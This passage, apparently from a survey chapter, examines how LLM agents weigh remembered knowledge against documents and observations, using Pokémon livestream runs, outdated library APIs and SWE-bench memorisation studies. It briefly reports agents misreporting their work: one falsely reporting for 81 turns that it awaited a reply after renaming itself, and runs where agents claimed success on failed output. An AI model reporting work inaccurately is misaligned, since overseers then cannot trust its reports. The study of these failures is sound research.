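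The internal studies and the question-answering results also differ on how similarity affects whether a model relies on memory or on the text. Ortu and colleagues found that models favored the remembered word more often when it was close in meaning to the word in the prompt. For the most similar pairs, Pythia 6.9B favored it almost 45% of the time. In *ClashEval*, models were more likely to follow a passage when it was close to the truth. Both results could be right, because the experiments differ in almost everything, including the size of the models and the meaning of "close". They don't settle whether an agent is more or less likely to notice that a game differs from the one it remembers when the difference is small.

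### Memory, documents and observations in one agent

An agent often has to compare what it remembers, what it reads and what it sees. Suppose it remembers that a key is in the cellar and a wiki page gives the same location, but the cellar looks empty. The wiki may be based on the same walkthrough that the model read in training, in which case the page adds almost no reason to search the cellar again.

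This mistake can make the agent slower to correct a false belief. If the agent treats the wiki as independent and nine times likelier to name the cellar if the key is there than if it isn't, its odds for the cellar rise from 19 to 1 to 171 to 1. It then needs five contrary observations, each with a likelihood ratio of three, to bring the belief down to 41%, compared with three without the wiki. The observations differ from both texts because they come from the live environment and can't be out of date in the same way.

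Tool output can still mislead a model. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) gives three causes of disagreement between a tool's output and a model's prior knowledge. The tool may return outdated information, it may return false information, or the model may have misused the tool. The third cause is easy to overlook because the output can be accurate. If an agent searches the wrong folder for a file and finds nothing, the result is true, but it would have been empty whether or not the file existed elsewhere. The result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agent should keep its belief that the file exists.

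An agent therefore can't rely on a fixed ranking of sources. The paper gives the example of a model that prefers a tool's answer to its own because the question is mathematical. That is a sensible default, but if the model entered the wrong numbers into the calculator, its own rough estimate would be more reliable. An agent needs to consider what this particular output would have looked like if its memory were right.

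*ClashEval* makes models look easy to persuade, but an agent may still hold on to a false memory, probably because an environment rarely contradicts it as explicitly as the passages in such an experiment do. For example, an agent playing a game may look for an item that exists only in the remake. Nothing on the screen will state that the item is missing from this version. The agent will find a blocked path or an empty room, which it could interpret as evidence against its memory or, just as easily, as a sign that it took a wrong turn.

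The agent's notes may also reinforce what the model remembers, as a supporting passage did for GPT-4. A single restatement of the remembered answer restored much of that model's resistance to two contrary texts. The agent's observations also arrive surrounded by other text, which seemed to weaken the effect of a correct passage in *ClashEval*. None of the question-answering experiments tested these explanations on agents, but they suggest that the same model could believe documents too readily and still hold to its memory when its own observations contradict it.

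Both tendencies can appear in one run. An agent might remember correctly that a potion restores health, read a false wiki entry that calls it poison, and throw the potion away. The same agent might walk into a wall twenty times because it remembers a door there. Telling the agent to trust the context more would help with the wall but make the potion mistake more likely.

### Reporting the familiar object

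With images, prior knowledge can interfere before a model starts weighing memory against what it sees. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this by asking models that accept images to count the legs of animals pictured with one extra leg, such as a bird with three or a dog with five. The test uses 91 well-known animals, 23 birds and 68 mammals, each shown at three sizes, for a total of 273 images. The hypothesis is that a model has absorbed so much text and so many pictures about dogs that it will answer "four" without properly counting, and the paper concludes that the models are biased.

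The design distinguishes miscounting from reliance on memory, which would look the same with ordinary pictures. If a model reports four legs on a normal dog, it may have counted them or remembered them. On a five-legged dog, a model that counts badly should sometimes answer six, while one that relies on memory should keep answering four. The different sizes help check whether the extra leg was too small to see.

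An agent playing from screenshots has to weigh memory against what it sees whenever a modified game has familiar graphics. If it describes an altered room as the standard one, its notes omit the change, and later steps that rely on those notes can't take it into account. Giving the agent a text description avoids this problem only if an ordinary program writes the description, because a second vision model might also describe the standard room.

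By the odds rule, a surprising report from a model can be much stronger evidence than a report that everything looks as expected. In an invented example, a model with a constant chance of being misled reports four legs on 99% of normal dogs and 60% of five-legged ones, and otherwise reports five. If we are 95% sure that a dog is normal, the odds are 19 to 1. A report of four legs is only 1.65 times likelier if the dog is normal, so it raises the odds only to about 31 to 1. The model would probably have reported four legs even if the dog had five. A report of five legs is 40 times likelier if the dog really has five, so it lowers the odds to less than 1 to 2, which is enough to overturn the original belief.

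## How one false recollection can steer a long run

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player gives him any drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants Tea, an item that doesn't exist in Blue. When Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro played Blue in 2025, it decided at several points that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, a commentary on Google's technical report for the model, presents the episode as a case of training data misleading an agent that it usually helps.

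The recollection was nearly right. In both versions, a thirsty guard lets the player through in return for a drink, so meeting him is no evidence of whether the agent's version has the Tea. The agent's instructions identified the game as Blue, but the name only helps a model that also remembers which version has the Tea.

### From a memory to a goal

Experiments on other agents and the design of the harness suggest how the error could last so long. The harness had the model keep a list with a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus several more for things like exploration. Suppose the model recalls that the guard wants Tea and adds "find the Tea" to the list. The guard could have disproved the recalled claim by accepting a lemonade, but the goal presupposes that the Tea exists and leaves only its location in question. At later steps, the model doesn't have to recall anything about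 the remakes, because the goal is already in its context.

Every 100 turns the harness cleared the history and kept a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. A summary normally includes the current goal but may well leave out the houses the agent has searched without success. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in software work. An agent inspects several files, decides a certain function is making a test fail, and shortens its notes to say it has found the root cause. If a later test contradicts this, the agent no longer has the observations and can't check whether they fit another explanation.

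Summaries can remove doubt as well as evidence. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversations into stored facts for an agent. In the test conversations, someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator, which was true at the time, but she later lost those rights in a session the agent never saw. Both products stored a flat statement that she had been promoted to administrator, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the conversation included the correction, the agent wrongly granted none, though each condition had only 16 requests. The Tea is a similar case, because the claim was true of the remakes and nothing in the run stated that it was false here.

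The wording of a stored claim affected the agents more than its source. When the memory listed Alice's clearance as "admin", all five models that Kwon tested wrongly granted 81% of requests. When it described her as "probably" an admin, they granted between 0% and 40%. Adding that the claim came from a user changed the rate for only one of the five models, or two if a drop of two points counts. An agent that recalls the Tea with some doubt might therefore keep looking for alternatives, but only if it records that doubt in its notes.

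Once set, the goal determines what the agent does and therefore what it sees. *Belief Memory* calls this self-reinforcing error. In its example, an agent records that a service has failed after several timeouts, then avoids it in later sessions and never gets the chance to see it work. An agent looking for Tea likewise has no reason to buy a lemonade and offer it to the guard, although doing so would show within a few steps whether the guard accepts it.

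The agent then treats each empty room as a sign that the search isn't finished. *Research Notes*, an anonymous 2025 account of running three models on Pokémon Red, lists similar cases from the livestream of Claude playing the game. Claude believed that a route to Vermilion City avoided a cave called Mt. Moon, and spent long hours looking for it in a blank rock wall. On a ship, it mistook several passengers for the captain and spent hours at a time looking for the secret way to get the captain's item from them. It took these failures as a reason to try harder rather than as evidence against the belief.

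### Evidence that nobody uses

An early error can persist through a run even when later evidence contradicts it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on question-answering tasks. The error that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those (about 60 of the 95 runs) no agent acted on it. An LLM (Claude) annotated the runs, so the percentages depend on its judgement of what counts as a contradiction.

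Agents may not even mention the evidence. Engländer and colleagues used an LLM to classify the runs in which an agent had seen a planted solution and not used it. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, the agent did not acknowledge the solution in its reasoning. The agents carried on with their original plan without having rejected the solution as a trap.

Returning an agent to an earlier state doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would repeat. A restored agent would probably repeat a false recollection too, because the recollection comes from the model's parameters, which restoring a checkpoint doesn't change. Gemini's return to the Tea at several points fits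 this explanation, although a leftover note would also explain it.

Agents also repeat themselves because they have lost the record of what they did. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 histories from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each ending just before the model's next action. The model repeated its latest tool call in 3.3% of samples when the history included that call and its result, and in 48.8% when both were removed. Over whole tasks, 29.0% of runs contained at least one such loop when the model had its full history, and 57.3% when it worked from summaries. But a quarter of the runs with summaries repeated a call that was still in the context word for word, so better records would solve only part of the problem.

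Stronger models also fail more often in runs where they loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others, though harder tasks might cause both the loops and the failures.

Chen and colleagues count a step as a loop only if the agent makes the same call and gets the same result. This definition would catch an agent that keeps talking to the guard and getting the same reply. It would miss most of the search for the Tea, because each new house gives a new observation. A program that checks only for repetition can therefore fail to flag a long search for something that doesn't exist.

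### Context poisoning

Google's team calls what happened to Gemini "context poisoning". A false claim enters the agent's goals, notes or summaries, and the agent treats it as fact in later steps. The agent can write the false claim itself, without any attack, and the claim doesn't have to come from prior knowledge. In a simulated company that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply.

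According to Google's team, poisoning can take a very long time to undo when many parts of the context contain the misinformation. Suppose the goals, the summary and the notes all mention the Tea, and the agent has a 50% chance of correcting each one when it revises them. If the chances are independent, it corrects all three at once only one time in eight, and it may copy the error from any that remain back into the others. The harness also had a critic, but its advice came from the model's training data too and could often be wrong, according to the developer's page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025).

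Goals based on a false recollection can lead to strange plans. At one point Gemini proposed to walk into a house and out again, hoping that a guard would have moved. It also let all its Pokémon faint on purpose to return to the nearest Pokémon Center, which costs the player half their money. Both plans make some sense for an agent that believes it has exhausted the ordinary ways forward. The model may be reasoning tolerably well from a false premise in its context.

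Giving the agent a longer history isn't a reliable fix. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Chen and colleagues' agent looped less with its full history, but those runs used about 24,000 tokens per task. An agent could plausibly do worse with too little history at that scale and with too much at Gemini's.

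### Blue roofs in Cerulean City

Prior knowledge led the model to recall the Tea, which wasn't there. It can also make a model misread what it sees. In later Pokémon games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. The Claude runs used a colourised version of Pokémon Red in which the roofs in Cerulean City are blue. Claude Opus 4.7, looking for the Pokémon Center there in 2026, walked past a building labelled "Poké" and said it was the shop because of its blue roof. People who follow these runs report that every model makes this mistake on first reaching the city.

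The model identified the colour correctly but gave a colour rule from other games more weight than the label. If it writes only "the shop is here" in its notes, it will have no record at later steps that the claim rests on that rule.

Opus 4.7 recovered because its harness let it save screenshots. When it later came across the shop, it seemed confused, checked a screenshot, and concluded that the building labelled "Poké" was probably the Pokémon Center. The screenshot showed the label, which a written conclusion about the shop would probably have left out. This is one anecdote, but it fits the argument for keeping old observations recoverable.

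Goals can also distort what a model sees. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, from December 2025, describes how an earlier version of Claude searched a hideout for an elevator for hours and eventually mistook a grey wall for it, although it had seen the real one before. The closer it was to its goal, the less it seemed to rely on the screen. Elsewhere, while looking for an open path, it walked straight past a tree that it had to cut down, and it noticed the tree only minutes later, on the way back, after giving up on the path. An agent searching for an item that its game doesn't contain may likewise report seeing it, and this apparent observation would then support the false memory.

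### Professor Oak's aide

*Research Notes* contains a case where agents would have done better to trust their memory, although the Tea and the blue roofs suggest they should trust it less. At the start of Pokémon Red, the player has to meet Professor Oak in the grass north of the first town. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 all knew this, but they often mistook the aide with glasses in Oak's laboratory for Oak. They then spent hundreds of actions there trying to advance the story, even after talking to the aide more than once.

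Here the models' prior knowledge was correct, and the false claim came from a misread screen. If the models had trusted their memory more, they would have left the laboratory and walked into the grass. Telling them to trust it less would have weakened their best reason to leave.

*Research Notes* concludes that the models can't treat their knowledge of the game as more credible than random text in their context. That can't be the full explanation, because the models also rejected correct text. The harness gave them their location, read directly from the game's memory, and they still argued that it must be an error until the prompt included a stern instruction not to. In all these cases, the models stuck to their own earlier assertions, whether the contrary evidence came from their knowledge of the game, the screen or the harness.

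This also limits how much distrusting memory could have helped with the Tea. Distrust can help before the model writes the goal down, and an instruction to disregard prior knowledge partly worked in Google's second run. After that, the Tea is listed among the agent's own goals and no longer looks like a memory. An agent that ranks its context above its memory would then follow the goal, even if it correctly recalled that the guard accepts lemonade.

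The three models differed in how readily they gave up a false claim. o3 misjudged the position of the balls containing the first Pokémon, putting them two tiles too far left, and maintained this error for hundreds of actions although the screen contradicted it. *Research Notes* attributes this to o3's better grasp of its context, which preserved the mistake along with everything else. Claude 3.7 made similar mistakes but was noticeably more likely to stop and call its own earlier statements nonsense.

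### Leaving loops sooner

Later versions of Claude got better at noticing they were stuck. In 2025, Claude 3.7 went through Mt. Moon, got lost, dug its way back to the start and tried again more than 100 times. Opus 4.5 noticed repetition in its context more often, varied its approach, and got through the same cave with little trouble. But it still spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around a gym whose entrance was behind a tree it had to cut down. It knew that cutting was involved, but tried to cut through the roof. After about 13,000 steps elsewhere, it came back and found the tree almost at once.

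*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* still warns that one wrong assumption in a note can "crater progress for days". Better loop-breaking makes the agent leave sooner but doesn't remove the assumption. A break sometimes helps, as it did at the gym, but an agent that returns with the same false note may well fail in the same way.

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. It seemed to leave loops sooner than Opus 4.5, although one observer found it a little more stubborn than Opus 4.6. But it sometimes moved on too soon, abandoning puzzles it could have solved and wasting time travelling between them. *On getting unstuck*, an essay about this run, notes that the model "still got stuck a lot" and identifies wrong assumptions as a common element.

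Google's models had similar trouble after Gemini 2.5. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a test in which agents have to work out an environment's rules for themselves, includes a manual analysis of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them the agent settled on a poor strategy without systematically testing other hypotheses, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. (A run could show both problems.)

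### Why the streams can't give a rate

The livestreams can't show how common false recollections are or how fast they are disappearing, because the harnesses differed between models and changed over time. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out that Gemini's developer was adjusting the harness during the run, and on the Gemini Plays Pokemon page, the developer asks readers not to treat the two projects as a serious competition. Opus 4.7 had tools for zooming in and saving screenshots that earlier versions lacked, and could press more buttons in a single step. It also never had a Pokémon that could dig its way out of a cave, an ability that had made its predecessors lose much of their progress. Any of these differences could explain part of the improvement.

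There are also too few runs to estimate how often the error occurs. If the Tea error appears in the only run anyone has watched, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such runs that contain it is 2.5% to 100%. To get a useful rate, researchers would have to repeat the run many times with the same model and harness. They would also have to count the times the agent recalled something correctly, or noticed a mistake and dropped it, which viewers are much less likely to remember than a search that lasts for hours.

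Controlled comparisons exist, but they don't isolate the effect of false recollections. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140, against a human record of about 40,435. These totals don't show whether a slow run involved a false belief or just poor navigation. The first badge also comes well before the thirsty guard, so none of these runs had to get past him.

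*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) counts false beliefs and corrections in ARC-AGI-3 games. Across 119 successful runs, LLM agents accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 (76%). Human players corrected 11 of 15 (73%). The agents recorded far more wrong conclusions per run, but they also write out much more of their reasoning than people say aloud, so this difference is hard to interpret. The 76% probably overstates how often agents correct false beliefs, because a run in which one persisted was less likely to succeed. The games were also unfamiliar, so the agents had no walkthrough of another version to recall.

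## Software that has changed since training

Developers keep changing most of the software that agents work with, unlike Pokémon Blue, which has stayed the same since the 1990s. A model's knowledge of a program may therefore be accurate for one release but wrong for the one installed.

### Many versions in one memory

Most programs rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other programmers maintain. When maintainers want to replace a function, they usually deprecate it first, meaning it still works but they intend to remove it. Code from before the change stays online next to code from after it, and a model learns from both. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls.

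Training text can contain more new usage than old. Wang and colleagues searched public Python code for 145 deprecated functions and their replacements, and found 9,022 pieces of code that used an old function and 19,103 that used a new one. The balance varied by library, with new functions about five times as common as old ones for NumPy, but old ones ahead for Transformers, by 100 to 63. A model trained a few years before this search would have had a larger share of old code in its training text. An old call can therefore cause errors even when it is in the minority, if it is common enough for the model to generate it.

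An agent has to look up which version of a library is installed, even if it remembers every release perfectly, because its training text doesn't record what a particular machine is running. A company may keep a library at its 2021 version because other parts of its system depend on it, and in that case using the modern call would be a mistake.

### One function, three names

PyTorch, a machine learning library, has a function for least-squares problems. Given matrices A and B, it finds the X for which AX comes closest to B. The function was originally called `torch.gels`. PyTorch's developers deprecated it in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021.

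Suppose an agent writes `torch.lstsq(B, A)` from memory. The call works on a PyTorch version from 2020 and works with a warning on the version from June 2021. On a current version, it fails with an error message that contains the function's new name. The failure is obvious, and the agent can use the message to correct the call in a step or two.

Wang and colleagues describe the last change as a move to another part of the library that left the parameters alone. In fact the developers also reversed the order of the arguments. An agent that updates only the name and writes `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)` has asked for the X that brings BX closest to A. The two matrices need the same number of rows either way, so the swap doesn't cause an error. If A is 2 and B is 6, the right answer is 3 and the swapped call returns one third. This is a silent failure, because the program runs and does something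 else. (The error message on current versions does mention the reversal, so an agent that tries the old call and reads the whole message is better off than one that half-remembers the change.)

A changed default value can also cause a silent failure, because the call looks the same and only the result differs. In the earlier calculation of when to check a claim, *c* is the loss from acting on a wrong one. That loss is a step or two when the call produces an error, but when the failure is silent it includes everything the agent builds on the wrong result before somebody notices.

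### How often models wrote the old call

Wang and colleagues cut off each of their 28,125 pieces of code just before the line with the old or new function, and had seven models write the next line. The models ranged from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-3.5. Only 9% to 23% of the completions used either the old function or its replacement, and 25% to 37% of those used the old one.

The surrounding code affected which function the models used much more than the choice of model did. When the original programmer had used the old function, the models used it in 70% to 90% of the completions that were counted, compared with 9% to 18% when the programmer had used the new one. The models seem to have inferred the age of the code from its variable names and other calls, and continued in the same style. This is useful in an old project that isn't being updated, but it hinders an agent that has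 to modernise one, because nearly all the code in its context points towards the old call.

The models chose the old function in 50% to 70% of cases for PyTorch but in fewer than 20% for NumPy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how similar the code around the old and new functions is, because models can't use similar surrounding code to tell the two apart. Their figures support this only loosely. For seaborn, a charting library, the surrounding code was as dissimilar as for NumPy, but the models used the old function 20% to 60% of the time.

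These models are now very old, and the percentages aren't error rates. Nobody ran the completed code, and most of the prompts probably didn't show which version was installed, so some of the old calls may have been right for the project they came from.

### Asking for a particular version

A fairer test states the version and runs the code. *GitChameleon* (2024) did this with 116 Python problems. Its successor, *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), has 328, each written around a documented change in one of 26 libraries. The prompt names the version, and the model's answer runs against tests with that version installed. The releases date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen text about them. The difficulty was in picking the right version from several that the model knew.

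The best models of the time solved about half the problems. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 51.2%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored just under 49%. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering often lowered its score, and o1's fell to 41.2%. Perhaps reasoning helps little when a model hasn't reliably learned which release a function belongs to. Some of the failures may have nothing to do with versions, but the results can't show how many, because the benchmark doesn't include the same problems without a version requirement.

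Error messages helped much more. Each problem has a short visible test and a longer hidden one. When a first answer failed, Misra and colleagues gave the model the error from the visible test and let it try again. GPT-4.1-mini's score on the hidden tests rose from 44.2% to 68.0%, and most other models gained between 10 and 25 points. GPT-4.1-mini's score on the visible tests rose more, from 50.0% to 79.3%, so the gap between its two scores nearly doubled. The gap widened for every model, because the model sees errors only for mistakes the visible test catches and gets no message about others in the same answer.

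One benchmark problem required a violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0 with the smoothing bandwidth scaled by 1.5. GPT-4o-mini set the bandwidth with `bw`, a parameter deprecated in that version, and the benchmark's test failed the answer with a message recommending `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Without the test, an agent would have got a plot with at most a warning, because deprecated parameters usually still work.

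Models did best on changes in what a function does, solving 55% to 65% at the first attempt, and worst on newly added features, at 25% to 50%. This is surprising because one would expect changes in behaviour to be the hardest, since they are the most likely to cause silent failures. They were also the rarest kind in the benchmark. Perhaps the ones that reach a list of documented changes are those programmers discuss most, so models recall them well.

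### Six applications over several years

*A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) found that agents did better on new releases of desktop applications than on old ones. If old documentation misled the models, they should have done worse. The study tested four releases, spaced over several years, of each of six applications, including the 3D modelling program Blender and the mapping program QGIS. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted the same 255 tasks on each release by writing code against the application's programming interface, and a script checked the file that the agent saved. A task counted as solved if one of three attempts passed.

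Both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all six applications. In QGIS, DeepSeek rose from 41% to 69% and Haiku from 33% to 65%. One task was to colour a map of countries by GDP in bands of equal width. In QGIS 3.10 the agent had to build eleven bands by hand, and it failed after 33 turns. QGIS 3.44 has an operation that creates all the bands from a single width, and the same agent finished in 11 turns.

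Convenient new operations can evidently outweigh any advantage that an older release gets from the model's memory of it. The experiment doesn't measure that advantage separately, because each release changes both the interface and the model's familiarity with it. Between Blender 2.79 and 4.2, the number of turns that agents spent finding out how the interface worked fell by 84% for Haiku and 68% for DeepSeek. Blender's developers overhauled the interface in version 2.80, in 2019, so models may have read far more about the new interface than the old one. If so, part of the improvement came from better recall.

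In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues found 581 silent failures, runs in which the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed inspection. The agent had carried out some kind of check in 569 of these runs, but in 153 of those it did not independently read back the result. Wu and colleagues don't say what caused the failures, and the agent remembering another release is only one possible cause.

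Some failures go unnoticed because the interface makes it hard to check the current state. QGIS has a function that sets the angle of a map symbol but none that returns it. In a follow-up experiment, Wu and colleagues built a simpler set of commands for each application, then did not let DeepSeek use the ones that display the current state. Its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3% across eight applications, and by 30 points in the spreadsheet program Calc. In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair that stood sideways to a table so that it faced the table. Without checking the chair's orientation first, the agent rotated it by 180 degrees, which left it sideways, and got a response that the command had succeeded.

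### Menus that have moved

An agent that uses the mouse gets even less help from errors than one that writes code. A call to a function that no longer exists stops the program, but an agent that opens the menu where a command was three releases ago only sees a list of other commands. It could conclude that the command has moved, that it has opened the wrong menu, or that this edition lacks the feature.

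An agent can also do the wrong thing without noticing. In Blender 2.79, the right mouse button selected objects by default, and a left click moved a marker called the 3D cursor. Since version 2.80, the default has been to select with a left click. An agent used to the newer default that left-clicks a chair in 2.79 will only move the marker. If it then presses the delete key, it will remove whatever was already selected.

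Most tests of agents on changed interfaces have used changes other than software updates. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) repeated tasks on a phone with the interface in Chinese, with a dark theme, with reworded instructions, and in a tablet layout. Hardly any agent succeeded consistently across the variations. The tablet layout lowered success rates the most, and many of the open-source agents fell to near zero.

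That shows a strong dependence on the usual phone layout. Prior knowledge could be part of the reason, since an agent may expect a button at the bottom of the screen because it has nearly always been there. But a new layout also makes the picture harder to interpret, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The agent's first move would be more informative. If it taps where the phone layout has the button, and nothing is there, it was probably acting on expectation.

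*AndroidReality* (2026) notes that developers build and test phone agents mainly on clean interfaces that don't change during the task. According to *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), existing robustness tests add artificial or temporary disturbances, whereas real users' apps differ from one another permanently because of their settings and history. To measure the effect of another lasting change, such as a redesigned menu, researchers would have to give mouse-using agents the same task in two real releases of one program and record where they look first. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) does something similar for agents that call functions. Its simulated websites change over time, and a model acting as the system's architect decides which functions to deprecate and suggests workarounds.

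### When the manual is out of date as well

The obvious way to correct an agent's outdated knowledge is to let it read the documentation. Misra and colleagues collected the relevant pages for every problem and retrieved three for each attempt. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 58.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 56.1%, although the search found only about half of the relevant pages.

Wu and colleagues gave four models complete offline copies of the official documentation for eight applications and told them to consult it when unsure. This made almost no difference to their scores. Kimi K2.5 rose from 70.9% to 72.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 77.4% to 75.5%, and Haiku and DeepSeek fell by a point or two. With 368 tasks, each difference is four to seven tasks, which could easily be chance. Reading the documentation did take up tokens, and the share that Haiku used for exploring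 rose from 28.8% to 36.2%.

The two results probably differ because the models in the first experiment received pages someone had already picked out for the problem, while the agent in the second had to find them in a whole library. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the extra material may have been irrelevant or about another version, but they didn't test this. The applications also let an agent inspect their functions at runtime. That information automatically matches the installed release, so the manual may have added little.

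An outdated manual may repeat what the model learned from the same edition during training. The agent then seems to have two independent sources for `torch.lstsq`, which PyTorch has since removed, and only an error message as evidence against it.

In that case the agent should trust the error message, since it comes from the installed program. But a call can run without an error and still be wrong. `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)` runs, and to find out that its arguments are in the wrong order, the agent needs either the manual for the installed version or a small problem with a known answer. The output may also describe the wrong installation. Many computers have several copies of Python, each with its own libraries, and an agent may check the version in one copy but run its program in another.

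The agents that Misra and colleagues tested had web search, and some could also run code with the correct library versions installed. Running code helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and search tool that can be compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DuckDuckGo, for example, solved 41.7% of the problems without it and 55.3% with it. Search without code execution looked much less useful. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems on its own, but only 24% to 34% as an agent with search alone. Search results about other releases may have misled it, or the agent program itself may have interfered. None of these experiments recorded which source an agent followed when its memory, the documentation and the program's output all conflicted.

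### Repositories that models already know

Models remember particular code repositories, the collections of files that make up a project, as well as libraries and applications. This matters a great deal for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI describes as 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories. The agent receives the repository as it was before the fix, together with the text of the bug report.

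*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could identify the file that needed fixing when given only the repository's name and the text of the issue. The answer had to match the file's full path. OpenAI's o3 got 76% right. About a quarter of the issues mention the path, but o3 still got 70% right on those without any file path or import statement.

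A good guess could explain some of this. Someone who has used Django, a framework for building websites, has a fair idea of where its database code is. So Liang and colleagues repeated the test with other issues. Averaging the values charted for the ten models gives:

| Source of the issues | Average share of correct files |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench issues | 64% |
| More recent issues from the same repositories | 50% |
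| Other popular Python repositories | 50% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember both individual issues and the SWE-bench repositories more generally. The averages support memory of individual issues better than memory of the repositories. On recent issues, the models did no better in SWE-bench repositories than in others of similar fame, such as NumPy and pandas. However, the paper's text gives a higher range for the recent issues than its chart does, and by those figures the models would do somewhat better in SWE-bench repositories. The drop of about 17 points appears when the issues are new, as expected if the models had seen the old issues and their fixes. Files that have moved or appeared since training could also contribute to the drop.

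Liang and colleagues also gave models the code that comes just before a fix, but not the issue description. In 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude 4 Opus wrote at least one of the changed passages exactly as the original programmer had. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 12.1%, so one-line changes that are easy to guess may not fully explain the result for Claude 4 Opus.

An agent that recalls the right file can skip most of the search. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 looked at a single file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified issues it solved, and at no more than three in 88.0%. Some of these cases don't require memory, because the issue contains the path. Either way, a score achieved with so little searching is weak evidence of how well the agent would navigate unfamiliar code.

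### The same code under other names

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. They renamed systematically, so when Django's `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, for example, other names containing "Query" got "Ledger" as well. A translator between the agent and the real repository converted the names in both directions, and the researchers used the original tests to check whether the bug was fixed.

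| Model | Original | Renaming only | All four changes | Rise in actions with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% | 81% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost the most, possibly because it attempted only the 300 issues for which Chen and colleagues had found the strongest signs of memorisation. Rewording the issue had little or no effect, while renaming caused most of the loss for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues broke down the actions of two models and found that more than 80% of the additional actions were for finding and reading code. In the original version of one Django task, the agent searched for a familiar function name in the right folder and soon found the bug. In the disguised version, it submitted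 the same fix but took 217 actions instead of 37.

Renaming could also hurt an agent that has never seen the project, because "LedgerSuite" describes a set of database queries less well than "QuerySet" does. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that people had opened after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if the model had lost the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference of that size. The number of actions the model took is better evidence, as it rose by only 8% on the new issues, compared with 76% on the old ones.

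Studies using questions about code have found a weaker version of the same result. In *SWE-QA* (2025), models averaged 68.59 points on questions about twelve SWE-bench repositories and 64.98 on questions about three less exposed repositories. But the scores for individual repositories ranged from 62 to 75, so the three may have been harder. When Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories in a similar test, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 4.6 points and DeepSeek's by about half a point. DeepSeek had taken far more actions, so it depended less on already knowing where to look.

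An agent working in a company's private repository probably can't recall where anything is, as with the disguised repositories. It will probably solve fewer problems than its benchmark score suggests and do much more searching. The drop may not be 6 to 14 points, however, because private code differs from Django in more than its names.

Chen and colleagues' renaming makes an agent's memory useless but not misleading, because no familiar names remain. A restructured repository, such as a company's modified copy of Django, can mislead the agent because most of the names are still there. If the agent opens a remembered path and the file is gone, it finds out at once. If the file is still there but the program no longer uses it, the agent can fix the bug in the wrong copy, and every command it runs will succeed.

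## Critics and verifiers that share the agent's memory

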